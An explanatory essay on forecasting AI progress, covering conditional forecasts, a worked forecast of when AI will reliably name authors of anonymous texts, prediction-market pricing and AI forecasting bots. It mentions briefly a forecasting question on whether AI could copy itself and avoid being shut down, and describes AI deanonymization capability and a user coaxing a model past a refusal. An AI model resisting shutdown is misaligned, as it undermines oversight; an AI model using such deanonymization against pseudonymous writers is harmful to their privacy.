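The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, but only to where the experts had been the year before. The average change was small, but some people made large changes in opposite directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level.

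The panel may have reacted too little to a year of fast progress. But AI's impact in 2040 also depends on laws, businesses and the public, so a few strong models should change that forecast less than they change a forecast of a 2027 test score. The panel also answered months before METR's study came out.

### Finding out in advance what would change minds

People can usually find a way to fit a result to what they already believe. One safeguard is to ask conditional questions before the result is known. Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2029, and someone asks how their answers would change if an outside evaluator reported a large speed-up at a second AI company by mid-2027:

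| | Chance of such a report | Milestone by 2029 if yes | Milestone by 2029 if no | Forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about AI progress | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 50% | 25% | 30% |

Each person's current forecast has to equal the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think the report is, or they have made a mistake. The two forecasters are 40 percentage points apart now and will be 30 points apart after either answer, so the question is worth asking. They would learn little from a question that both expect to resolve Yes.

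The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in an *adversarial collaboration* on AI risk, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Some of the forecasters were worried about an AI catastrophe this century, and others thought one very unlikely. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change minds, such as whether an evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The discussions hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts, and the answers to even the best questions would have closed only a small part of it. Much of the disagreement was about what happens long after 2030, so no test result in the next few years could settle it.

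Conditional answers don't show what causes what. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, so a "yes" doesn't show that voting for them would harm it. Similarly, companies may be most likely to pause development when progress is alarmingly fast. Even though every pause delays the milestone, it could then arrive sooner in futures with a pause than in futures without one.

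The AI Futures Project's November date is also conditional. A planner might give a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a deliberate slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the planner thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall forecast should be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

### Reacting too little and too much

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too little each time. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in April, August and November 2026. If each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence that the project is reacting too little.

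Repeated swings suggest the opposite problem, over-reaction. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the squared changes in a probability add up on average to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. If the forecast starts at 30%, the limit is 0.21. Going up to 70% and back adds up to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. A forecaster can exceed the limit on one question without making a mistake, but one who averages that much movement over many questions is over-reacting. The AI Futures Project's shift to later dates in 2025 and back again in 2026 fits this pattern too, so we can't tell from its record which mistake it made, if any.

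Readers can also over-react to a revised forecast. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, published in November 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the AI 2027 group's later dates as proof that AGI wasn't coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". But a later median still leaves some probability on the earlier years, and within five months the group had started moving its dates earlier again.

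In thezvi's view, many of the people who changed their dates in November 2026 were correcting an earlier failure to update, but some overcorrected and made superintelligence in 2027 their main expectation. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, but Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see this as one large correlated error rather than many separate ones. If they are right, forecasters shouldn't assume that the next surprise will also be a reason to move their dates earlier.

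For a single release, a forecaster can avoid much of the problem by writing down the score each trend predicts before the result comes out, then updating the forecast in stages. In the two-trend example, a surprising score that only the developer has reported might justify a ratio of 2, which moves the forecast from 55% to 63%. If an independent tester confirms it, the ratio rises to 3 and the forecast to 67.5%. If the tester can't reproduce it, the forecast goes back to about 55%.

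## A worked forecast of when AI will identify authors at a given accuracy

AI models can sometimes name the person who wrote an anonymous text. People who post under pseudonyms and journals that promise reviewers anonymity would like to know when models will do this reliably. "Identifying the author" can mean several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, so a forecaster has to separate them before setting dates.

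### Four tasks that share a name

In a *closed-set* test, a system has to pick a text's author from a list of K candidates, so an accuracy figure means little without K. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three open-source language models with only the candidates' names and no samples of their writing. The best model, Gemma, picked the right author 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8% of the time with fifteen. Random guessing would have scored 33.3% and 6.7%, so Gemma was barely better than chance both times.

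Without a list, the system has to name the author itself. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested the newest models this way in November (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026), and the forecast below starts from their results.

*Authorship verification* means deciding whether two texts have the same author. *AIDBench* (2024), an early benchmark that tests language models on emails, blogs, reviews, articles and research papers, already treated verification as a separate task from picking an author out of a list. A model that verifies well can still be poor at picking from a long list. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 fairly small models, and the best verifier had an error rate of 7.6% both on pairs by the same author and on pairs by different authors. If it compared an anonymous text with samples from 1,000 people, one of whom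 wrote the text, it would wrongly accept about 76 of the other 999.

*Account linking* uses what people say as well as how they say it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent web access and a summary of each person's posts. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. It seems to have identified only 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. The Hacker News success rate is probably too high for people who want to stay hidden, since everyone in that test had chosen to publish the link.

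Researchers studied the problem long before chatbots, and Narayanan and colleagues published *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* in 2012. But the older methods needed structured data, such as film ratings. Lermen and colleagues adapted one of these methods to match LinkedIn profiles with 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, it found 0.1% of the matches, while their own method found about 54%.

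### Accuracy and recall

*Precision* is the share of a system's answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of all the people it correctly identifies. On Hacker News, the agent's precision was 226/251, or 90%, and its recall was 226/338, or 67%. Accuracy is a different measure because it requires an answer every time.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best model that Desai and colleagues tested, named the right author for 27% of the recent public texts. When its stated confidence was 25% or more, which happened a quarter of the time, it was right in 87% of cases. Someone who used only those answers would still have identified about 22% of the authors, with few mistakes. The overall accuracy of 27% therefore understates the risk, because the stated confidence helps pick out most of the correct answers.

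Precision also depends on how often the true author is among the candidates. Suppose that when the author is a candidate, a system names the right person 60% of the time and the wrong person 5% of the time. When the author isn't a candidate, it still names someone 10% of the time. If the author is always a candidate, the system's precision is 60/65, or 92%. If the author is a candidate in only one case in ten, its precision is 6 / (6 + 0.5 + 9), or 39%. A company trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint may not know whether that person is on its list, so a published precision of 90% can be badly misleading.

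### What makes an author easy to name

Desai and colleagues used texts whose authors the models could not simply have memorised. Some were peer reviews whose authors had never become public. The others appeared online after the models had finished their main training. Each model got one text, without candidates, writing samples or web access. Fable 5.2 did best on all of them:

| Texts | Right author named |
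|---|---|
| 15,136 reviews for the 2020 machine-learning conference ICML | 55% |
| 398 reviews for AI conferences by six volunteers | 56% |
| 90 reviews for journals in the *Nature* family | 78% |
| 120 new papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 46% |
| Recent Reddit comments (username) | 31% |

Accuracy depended most on how much of a person's writing was already public. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. The researchers also asked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to rate how familiar it was with each author, given only the name. It then correctly attributed 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known, 20% by those it had rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown authors. However, raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit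 users it had rated as only a little familiar.

Accuracy also depends on the subject and setting. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Lermen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

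Longer texts are easier to attribute. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, a system is given a text and must find another by the same author among about 21,800 candidates. One model put a correct text among its top five for 13.5% of texts of up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) and for 54.3% of texts over 500 tokens. The long texts also differ in genre and language, so the gap may not be due to length alone. Genre alone makes a large difference, as the best models succeed on 84% of research papers and 9% of film and other media reviews.

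Adding many more candidates reduces a strong system's recall only modestly. When Lermen and colleagues increased the pool from 1,000 people to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%.

### Informal tests in 2026

Many people first heard of this ability in April, from a journalist who tried new models on her own unpublished writing. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of a political column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names, although its guesses for one of them were Piper and a mutual friend.

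Another prolific blogger repeated the test with three short unpublished passages, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave the right name. None of them identified the writer from any of four drafts of college applications from 2003. FlowingData quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude could identify from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel, but from fewer words of a eulogy.

A single try proves little, because the same model can answer differently each time. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi submitted one short text 30 times. The model gave Järviniemi's name 12 times, the right surname with the wrong first name once, and another Finnish writer's name 17 times. Cutting one sentence from a longer essay reduced correct answers from 6 out of 12 to none.

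The people who ran these tests were also unusually easy to identify. Mills had blogged under a real name for more than ten years, but reports in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Claude couldn't identify the author even from a published post that revealed the blog's title. Mills thinks the model recognises a style and then names the most famous writer who uses it. Järviniemi found some support for this. Given one bland sentence about a conversation with a parent, Opus 4.7 most often guessed a well-known blogger from the same online community. This tendency makes a model seem more accurate than it is when the person testing it is one of the few writers it usually names.

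Account details can leak into the answer. A user quoted in *Claude knows who you are* found that the model could identify them from their custom instructions alone. Desai and colleagues once saw a coding tool cite the account holder's email address as evidence, so they ran nearly all their tests through a plain programming interface. Refusals also complicate testing. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a writer had to persuade Opus 4.8 over four turns before it would guess, and its first twenty names were all wrong. Opus 4.7 correctly identified who wrote the same text without persuasion.

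These tests correctly suggested that fame and public writing matter most, but they can't provide a success rate because the testers were self-selected. *Truesight* proposes a controlled benchmark that would vary the number of candidates and the length of the text, and include people whose writing has never been public. It would also repeat the test after masking names and paraphrasing. The author had not built the benchmark, but its list of controls is useful to anyone writing a forecasting question.

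### The question

When will an AI model first name the right author for at least 80% of the texts in this test?

- The candidates are 1,000 volunteers, each of whom has published at least 50,000 words in English online under one name.
- Each volunteer writes 500 new words on a subject from a shared list, without using AI, and keeps the text private. The testers then remove names of people, places and employers.
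- The model gets one text at a time and the list of 1,000 names. It gets no writing samples, web access or account details.
- Anyone can buy access to the model. Only its first answer counts, and a refusal counts as wrong.
- A university tests the leading models every June and December from June 2027, with new texts each time. The milestone arrives on the day it publishes a score of 80% or more.

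A model whose true accuracy was 76% would reach 80% by luck about one time in five with 100 texts, but almost never with 1,000. The volunteers have to agree to the test, which also makes it ethical to run.

### From the evidence to the bins

The question and all the probabilities that follow are an illustration, and some of the inputs are guesses. The first thing to estimate is how well today's best model would do. The ICML reviews are the closest match, because they came from 3,342 people in one field, most of whom would have published papers. The calculation uses odds, so that each adjustment is a multiplication:

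| Step | Odds of a right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 on ICML reviews, without a list | 1.24 | 55% |
| Add a list of 1,000 names (× 1.75) | 2.17 | 68% |
| Shared subjects and no identifying names (× 0.5) | 1.09 | 52% |

The 1.75 comes from Lermen and colleagues, whose odds of finding someone rose from 1.23 to 2.15 when they cut their pool from 89,000 people to 1,000. The 0.5 is a guess at the effect of subject, which none of these studies measured separately. An essay on a common subject doesn't narrow down who wrote it the way a review of a specialised paper does.

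The next step is to estimate the pace of improvement in log-odds. There is no long series of scores for naming authors, so the estimate uses scores from a related task. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had supplied a text's wording, and which had supplied its ideas. The share of texts on which models got both right rose from 27% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 91% for the best models in November 2026. In log-odds, that is an increase of 3.3 over a little more than two years, or about 1.5 a year.

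A comparison of Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier, gives at least 1.6 a year on the ICML reviews and at least 4.7 on Reddit comments. But Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting, so part of that gain may have nothing to do with time. A pace of 1.5 a year is the safer choice. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4, so the wait from December 2026 is

12 months × (ln 4 − ln 1.09) / 1.5 ≈ 10.4 months.

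This projection could easily be wrong. Doubling or halving the starting odds changes the wait to 5 or 16 months, and doing the same to the pace changes it to 5 or 21 months. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the truth, the standard deviation of the wait on a logarithmic scale is about 0.7.

Accuracy might also stall below 80%. Many of the volunteers could be too obscure, or AI companies could train their models to refuse, although Desai and colleagues say that models rarely refuse at present. The forecast gives a stall a 15% chance. The probability that a model passes within *t* months then takes the same form as in the forecast for the 160-hour time horizon:

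0.85 × Φ( ln(*t* / 10.4) / 0.7 ).

This gives the following bins:

| Bin | Months to its end | Cumulative, no stall | Cumulative, with 15% chance of a stall | Bin probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to June 2027 | 7 | 29% | 24% | 24% |
| July to December 2027 | 13 | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 2028 | 25 | 89% | 76% | 23% |
| 2029–2030 | 49 | 99% | 84% | 8% |
| 2031 or later, or never | | | 100% | 16% |

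The median is December 2027. The hazard, meaning the chance that a model passes in a given period if none has passed before, is 49% for 2028 but only about a third for the two years after that. It falls because, if no model has passed by the end of 2028, the chance of a stall rises from 15% to 63%, making a stall the most likely explanation for the delay.

This forecast assumes that somebody pays for the test. If there were a 60% chance of that, the probability of a published pass by the end of 2030 would fall from 84% to 50%, even though the models would be just as capable. A journal worried about its reviewers' anonymity should use the 84%.

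### Which results would change the forecast

Most of the useful evidence would replace one of the inputs, so the forecaster can recalculate the bins directly instead of estimating a likelihood ratio. These are the cumulative probabilities if each result appeared now:

| New result | By June 2027 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 53% | 76% |
| A controlled benchmark like this one gives 65% | 51% | 78% | 85% |
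| A controlled benchmark like this one gives 35% | 5% | 30% | 68% |
| Texts of 500 words turn out to halve the odds | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| A test on obscure authors raises the chance of a stall to 35% | 19% | 41% | 58% |
| The question admits texts that AI has rewritten | 9% | 30% | 60% |

A controlled benchmark would have the largest effect because it would replace the whole table of odds with a measurement. Only the pace would then be uncertain, and the standard deviation would fall to 0.54.

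Scores by text length matter because the forecast assumes that 500 words reveal as much about who wrote them as an average ICML review does. Desai and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the volunteers' ordinary reviews but only 31% of their much shorter meta-reviews, which sum up other people's reviews. Only two people wrote the meta-reviews, so the gap may be partly due to those two writers rather than to length. A study that cut the same texts to different lengths would show how much length matters.

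A test on obscure authors could show that models can't reach 80% on this group of volunteers. Suppose models know little about 30% of the volunteers and name only a fifth of those correctly. That contributes 6 percentage points, so even a perfect score on everyone else would bring the total to just 76%. If the obscure group were 20% of the volunteers, a model could still pass by naming 95% of the others. This result would raise the chance of a stall so much because publishing 50,000 words doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise someone, as the example of Mills shows.

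Widespread rewriting by AI wouldn't affect the question as it stands, because the volunteers have to write without AI, but it would affect attempts to identify who wrote real anonymous texts. Suppose the test allowed rewritten texts, a quarter of the volunteers used AI, and models could name only half of those people. Models would then have to name 90% of the other volunteers to reach 80% overall.

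Half may be too low or too high. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing with AI is only a partial defence, because the content still reveals who wrote it. A user in *Claude knows who you are* says Opus 4.7 recognised them from unpublished fiction that was about 40% AI-written. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) suggests that asking a model to imitate another writer may not help much either, at least against software that compares two texts.

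Another report of a model recognising a famous writer's unpublished draft should hardly change the forecast, because people would publish such reports whether the score on this test was 35% or 65%.

### A harder version

Most people haven't published 50,000 words, so a harder version of the question uses 10,000 candidates with fewer than 5,000 public words each. A model can't identify people without samples of their writing, so the testers also supply 2,000 words of each candidate's earlier private writing. The other rules stay the same.

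There is little evidence for choosing a starting accuracy. Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of the authors it rated as unknown, but it had no writing samples to compare. The small model in Huang and colleagues' benchmark found a match for 54% of the longest texts, but it had five guesses, and the texts still contained clues from their subject matter. A starting accuracy of 20% is a guess between those figures. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which takes 22.2 months if the natural log of the odds rises by 1.5 a year.

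The starting score is less certain than before, but a given error matters less over a longer wait, so the forecast keeps the same spread of 0.7. It raises the chance of a stall to 40%, because 500 words on a shared subject may not contain enough personal style to tell 10,000 ordinary writers apart.

| Bin | Published authors, 1,000 candidates | Obscure authors, 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to June 2027 | 24% | 3% |
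| July to December 2027 | 29% | 10% |
| 2028 | 23% | 21% |
| 2029–2030 | 8% | 18% |
| 2031 or later, or never | 16% | 48% |

The median moves from December 2027 to the second half of 2030. Nearly half the probability is now in the last bin, mostly because of the 40% allowance for a stall. That allowance is a guess, and anyone who disagrees with it would do better to change it before arguing about the pace.

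In April 2026 Piper predicted that within a year or two, companies would be able to paste a former employee's anonymous review into an AI and learn who wrote it. There is a 21% chance that a model will pass the harder test by the end of April 2028. But her prediction could come true well before a model passes either test, because a company with 200 former employees has far fewer candidates than 10,000, and a review usually describes the reviewer's job, which narrows them further.

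## How markets, forecasting platforms and expert panels arrive at one number

The forecast for naming authors depended on one person's guesses, such as the 40% chance of a stall. Markets, platforms and panels collect many people's guesses and need a rule for combining them into one number. Depending on the rule, the same five expert answers can produce a published figure of 7% or 24%.

### How a trade moves the price

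In a market with few traders, a buyer may wait days for someone willing to sell. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way round this, a program that always offers to trade at a price it calculates. His formula, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, sets the price of a contract that pays $1 if the milestone arrives:

price = e^(Y/*b*) / (e^(Y/*b*) + e^(N/*b*))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No contracts the program has sold so far, and *b* is a constant that the market's creator chooses. The formula is simpler in log-odds, which equal (Y − N)/*b*, so each Yes contract sold raises the log-odds by 1/*b*.

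Suppose *b* is 100 and the price is 50 cents. To move the price to 60 cents, a trader must buy 100 × ln 1.5, or 40.5, contracts. The price rises as the trader buys, so the contracts cost about 55 cents each on average, or $22.31 in total. If the milestone arrives, the trader makes a profit of $18.23, which is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5). If it doesn't, the trader loses the $22.31, which is 100 × ln(0.5/0.4). Either way, the trader's gain or loss is 100 times the change in the logarithmic score from replacing a 50% forecast with a 60% one.

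The logarithmic score is proper, so traders do best by moving the price to what they believe and stopping there. For someone who believes the chance is 70%, the sums look like this:

| Moves the price from 50% to | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $22.31 | $6.07 |
| 70% | $51.08 | $8.23 |
| 80% | $91.63 | $5.41 |
| 90% | $160.94 | −$7.14 |

In a market that opens at 50%, the program can lose at most *b* × ln 2, here $69, so the creator in effect pays up to that much for a forecast. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move, and with *b* at 1,000 every cost in the table would be ten times as high. Someone with only $20 can't move the price all the way to 70%, so a market gives more weight to people with more money, some of whom have it because their earlier forecasts were right.

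Kalshi and Polymarket use an order book. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when two offers match. The number on the page is often the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. If these are 20 and 34 cents, the midpoint is 27 cents, which looks like a 27% forecast even though nobody has agreed to trade at that price.

Manifold's automated market maker uses a different formula. In its simplest form, the formula keeps the number of Yes contracts in a pool multiplied by the number of No contracts constant. If the pool starts with 100 of each, a trader who spends 10 units of play money on Yes moves the price from 50% to about 55%.

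The venues also differ in who settles disputes over a result. Kalshi rules on its own markets, Manifold usually leaves the decision to whoever wrote the question, and Polymarket has relied on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency token.

### What distorts prices on distant dates

At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴ today, or about 85 cents. It would be tempting to correct for this by dividing every four-year price by 0.85, but a No contract also ties up money for four years. A Yes and a No together cost $1 and pay $1, so whichever one people buy, they give up the interest. This leaves a range of prices at which nobody wants to bet:

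| Everyone believes the chance is | They buy Yes if it costs less than | They buy No if Yes costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 cents | 19 cents |
| 50% | 43 cents | 57 cents |
| 95% | 81 cents | 96 cents |

A contract that pays $1 if a milestone is reached can trade at 18 cents for years even when everyone gives the milestone a 5% chance, because betting against it earns less than a savings account. Contracts on near-certain events can stay priced too low for the same reason. The problem mostly disappears if the venue pays interest on open bets. Kalshi started doing so in 2024, and Polymarket began paying rewards for holding some long-dated contracts in 2025. Anyone reading the price of a distant event should check whether that market pays interest or rewards.

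Buyers of Yes and No may wait different lengths of time to be paid. If a contract is on whether a milestone will arrive before 2031, Yes could pay out next month, but No can't pay out until the deadline. That makes buying No less attractive and tends to push up the price of Yes.

When few people trade, prices are easy to move. Under the scoring rule with *b* at 100, $20 is enough to move a price from 27% to 40%. Someone would quickly trade it back in a busy market, but in a quiet market about 2035 the price may stay there long enough for a journalist to quote it.

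Market prices also reflect the chance of a strange ruling. If a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving, and a judge has a 10% chance of ruling that it arrived if it didn't, the contract is worth 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 37%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* criticizes traders for looking for resolution criteria that differ from a question's obvious meaning and betting on the difference.

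Inside information is mainly a problem close to a release, since nobody has any about a model that will exist in 2035. Staff at an AI company may know a model's test score weeks before the public does. If they trade on it, the price becomes more accurate, but everyone who bet against them loses money. Other people may then stay away, which makes the market thinner.

The strangest distortion applies to the biggest milestones. A trader might expect a dollar to matter less after AI has transformed the economy, either because everyone will be rich or because money will be useless. If *p* is the trader's belief and *v* is how much a dollar would matter in that world compared with a world where the milestone hasn't arrived, the highest price worth paying is

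*pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI reaches a capability by a given date. A trader who thinks this is 50% likely, but would value a dollar half as much if it happened, would pay up to 33 cents. A programmer with the same belief who expects AI to take their job might value a dollar twice as much if it happened, and would pay up to 67 cents. The market price could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of the probability, depending on who is trading.

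### How Metaculus combines its forecasts

Nobody on Metaculus has to lock up money, so interest rates don't affect its numbers. Metaculus calculates its combined forecast, the *community prediction*, from each person's latest forecast. It numbers these from oldest to newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*, so newer forecasts count more. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median. On a question about a date, it is a weighted average of everyone's probability curves.

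On the Millennium question, which had seventeen forecasters, the newest forecast gets 15% of the weight and the oldest gets 0.6%. On the question about weakly general AI, which had about 1,800 forecasters, the newest 57 or so have as much weight as all the others put together. The combined forecast therefore reflects far fewer people than the headcount suggests. This keeps it more up to date, but it also means that a few dozen excited newcomers drawn by a dramatic release can move the date without anyone having changed their mind.

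Averaging forecasters' whole probability curves preserves their disagreement. If half the weight is on forecasts around 2028 and half on forecasts around 2040, the combined curve has two peaks. Its median falls between them, perhaps in 2034, a year that hardly anyone considers likely. The quartiles show how widely the forecasts are spread, but people tend to quote only the median.

### From a panel's answers to one figure

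A survey team can choose among several averages. The table applies four of them to the probabilities that five imaginary experts give for a milestone arriving by 2030. In the last column, the most sceptical expert says 5% instead of 1%.

| Method | 1%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 25% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Mean of log-odds | 15% | 20% |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized | 7% | 11% |

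The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. The mean of log-odds gives extreme answers more weight, treating the difference between 1% and 5% as larger than the difference between 20% and 50%. That is sensible if a sceptic chose 1% carefully, but not if they just meant "very unlikely". A single answer of 0% makes the average 0%. Many researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave that answer, so a team would have to change such answers before using this method.

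*Extremizing* means pushing an average away from 50%, here by multiplying the log-odds by 1.5. This can make sense when people have different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then sees a different result that raises their forecast to 70%. Someone who saw both results would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and forecast 84%. If the two people had seen the same result, the right forecast would still be 70%.

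Experts on AI progress mostly read the same papers and look at the same METR charts, so there is little reason to extremize their forecasts much. Extremizing would also narrow the range of dates. Multiplying log-odds by 1.5 turns a 25% chance by one date into 16%, and a 75% chance by a later date into 84%, which leaves less probability before the first date and after the second.

### Who answers

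A panel's figure also depends on whom the survey team invited and who replied. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups, 65% of the people at a conference on artificial general intelligence replied, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 among the conference-goers and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three groups. The overall median was also 2040 because the conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

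Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 answered its survey. People who think a lot about the future of AI, or who have more free time, may have been more likely to reply. A large sample doesn't correct this kind of bias, so 2,778 replies can be as unrepresentative as 170.

Survey respondents also have less incentive than traders to put effort into a forecast, because they don't lose money if they answer carelessly. Paying them for accuracy helps only if the question resolves while they still care about the payment, which is hard to arrange for questions about 2060.

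Surveys also go out of date. The newest AI Impacts survey dates from December 2024, when the best models' 50% time horizon was still under an hour. The researchers it surveyed might well have changed their minds since then.

### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports the main experiment comparing the two approaches. Over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, more than 2,400 people made forecasts about 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned them either to order-book markets, which ranked them by earnings, or to *prediction polls*, where they stated probabilities and competed on Brier scores. Some of the poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams.

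The markets beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the result, which works much like extremizing. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

That last result seems to give only limited support for using a platform or panel to forecast distant AI dates, because a long question in that tournament lasted months, not decades. The study also didn't test the usual kind of survey panel. Its poll forecasters could update whenever they liked and received regular feedback on their scores, which most AI researchers who fill in a survey never get.

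*Crowd prediction systems*, a later comparison by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between markets and team polls. Choosing a small group of proven forecasters improved accuracy under both methods. Markets using the logarithmic scoring rule were more accurate than those using order books, especially on questions with little trading. Most questions about distant AI milestones attract little trading, but Kalshi and Polymarket use order books for them.

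### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now enter the same tournaments and trade on the same markets as people. A forecasting system typically consists of one or more language models inside software that searches for news, splits the question into smaller ones and combines several attempts into a final probability. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

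The best-known comparison of language models with people is ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). A program writes half of them from data such as inflation figures and counts of riots. The other half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND.

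In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from markets and platforms, which no AI had done when the institute projected parity for late 2026. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like theirs about two times in five. The result is compatible with either parity or a difference too small for the test to detect.

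Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally discuss their forecasts with each other and keep updating them, and teams tend to beat individuals. The newest AI systems have also never answered the same questions as those superforecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for how hard the questions were. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

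Another objection is that the AI may simply be copying the crowd. ForecastBench shows competitors the current market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying is worth, using ForecastBench's own scoring scale for market questions, on which higher is better:

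| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The basic models would have done better by copying the market price than by trying to improve on it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so failing to beat the market isn't only a weakness of AI.

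A forecast copied from another source adds almost nothing to a combined estimate, as when a market gives a milestone a 30% chance and an AI that has read the market gives 31%. Two AI systems can also agree because they use similar models and read the same web pages. When Astral Codex Ten asked two companies' systems how likely the rate of colds in the US was to halve by 2040, they gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster's estimate of 5–10% is more reassuring than the agreement between the two systems.

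Metaculus runs live contests on events whose outcome nobody knows yet. Developers often test their AI systems on past events as well, but the answer can leak in through training data or a misdated search result, so Metaculus trusts live results more. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans came first and second and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%. On 5 September a bot won, which one man in Texas had built in under 150 hours. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth.

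Luck plays a large part in who wins the cup, because there are only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants. Only two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, even a forecaster who works with Preseen compares these placings to exhibition results.

Metaculus runs a stricter test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, so zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. In summer 2026 the bots scored −0.26, a difference of about 0.3%,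 which is far too small to distinguish from luck.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Including more bots in the average made the score much worse because most of the added bots were weak. Atanasov and Witkowski's study found that small, select groups of people also did better than larger groups.

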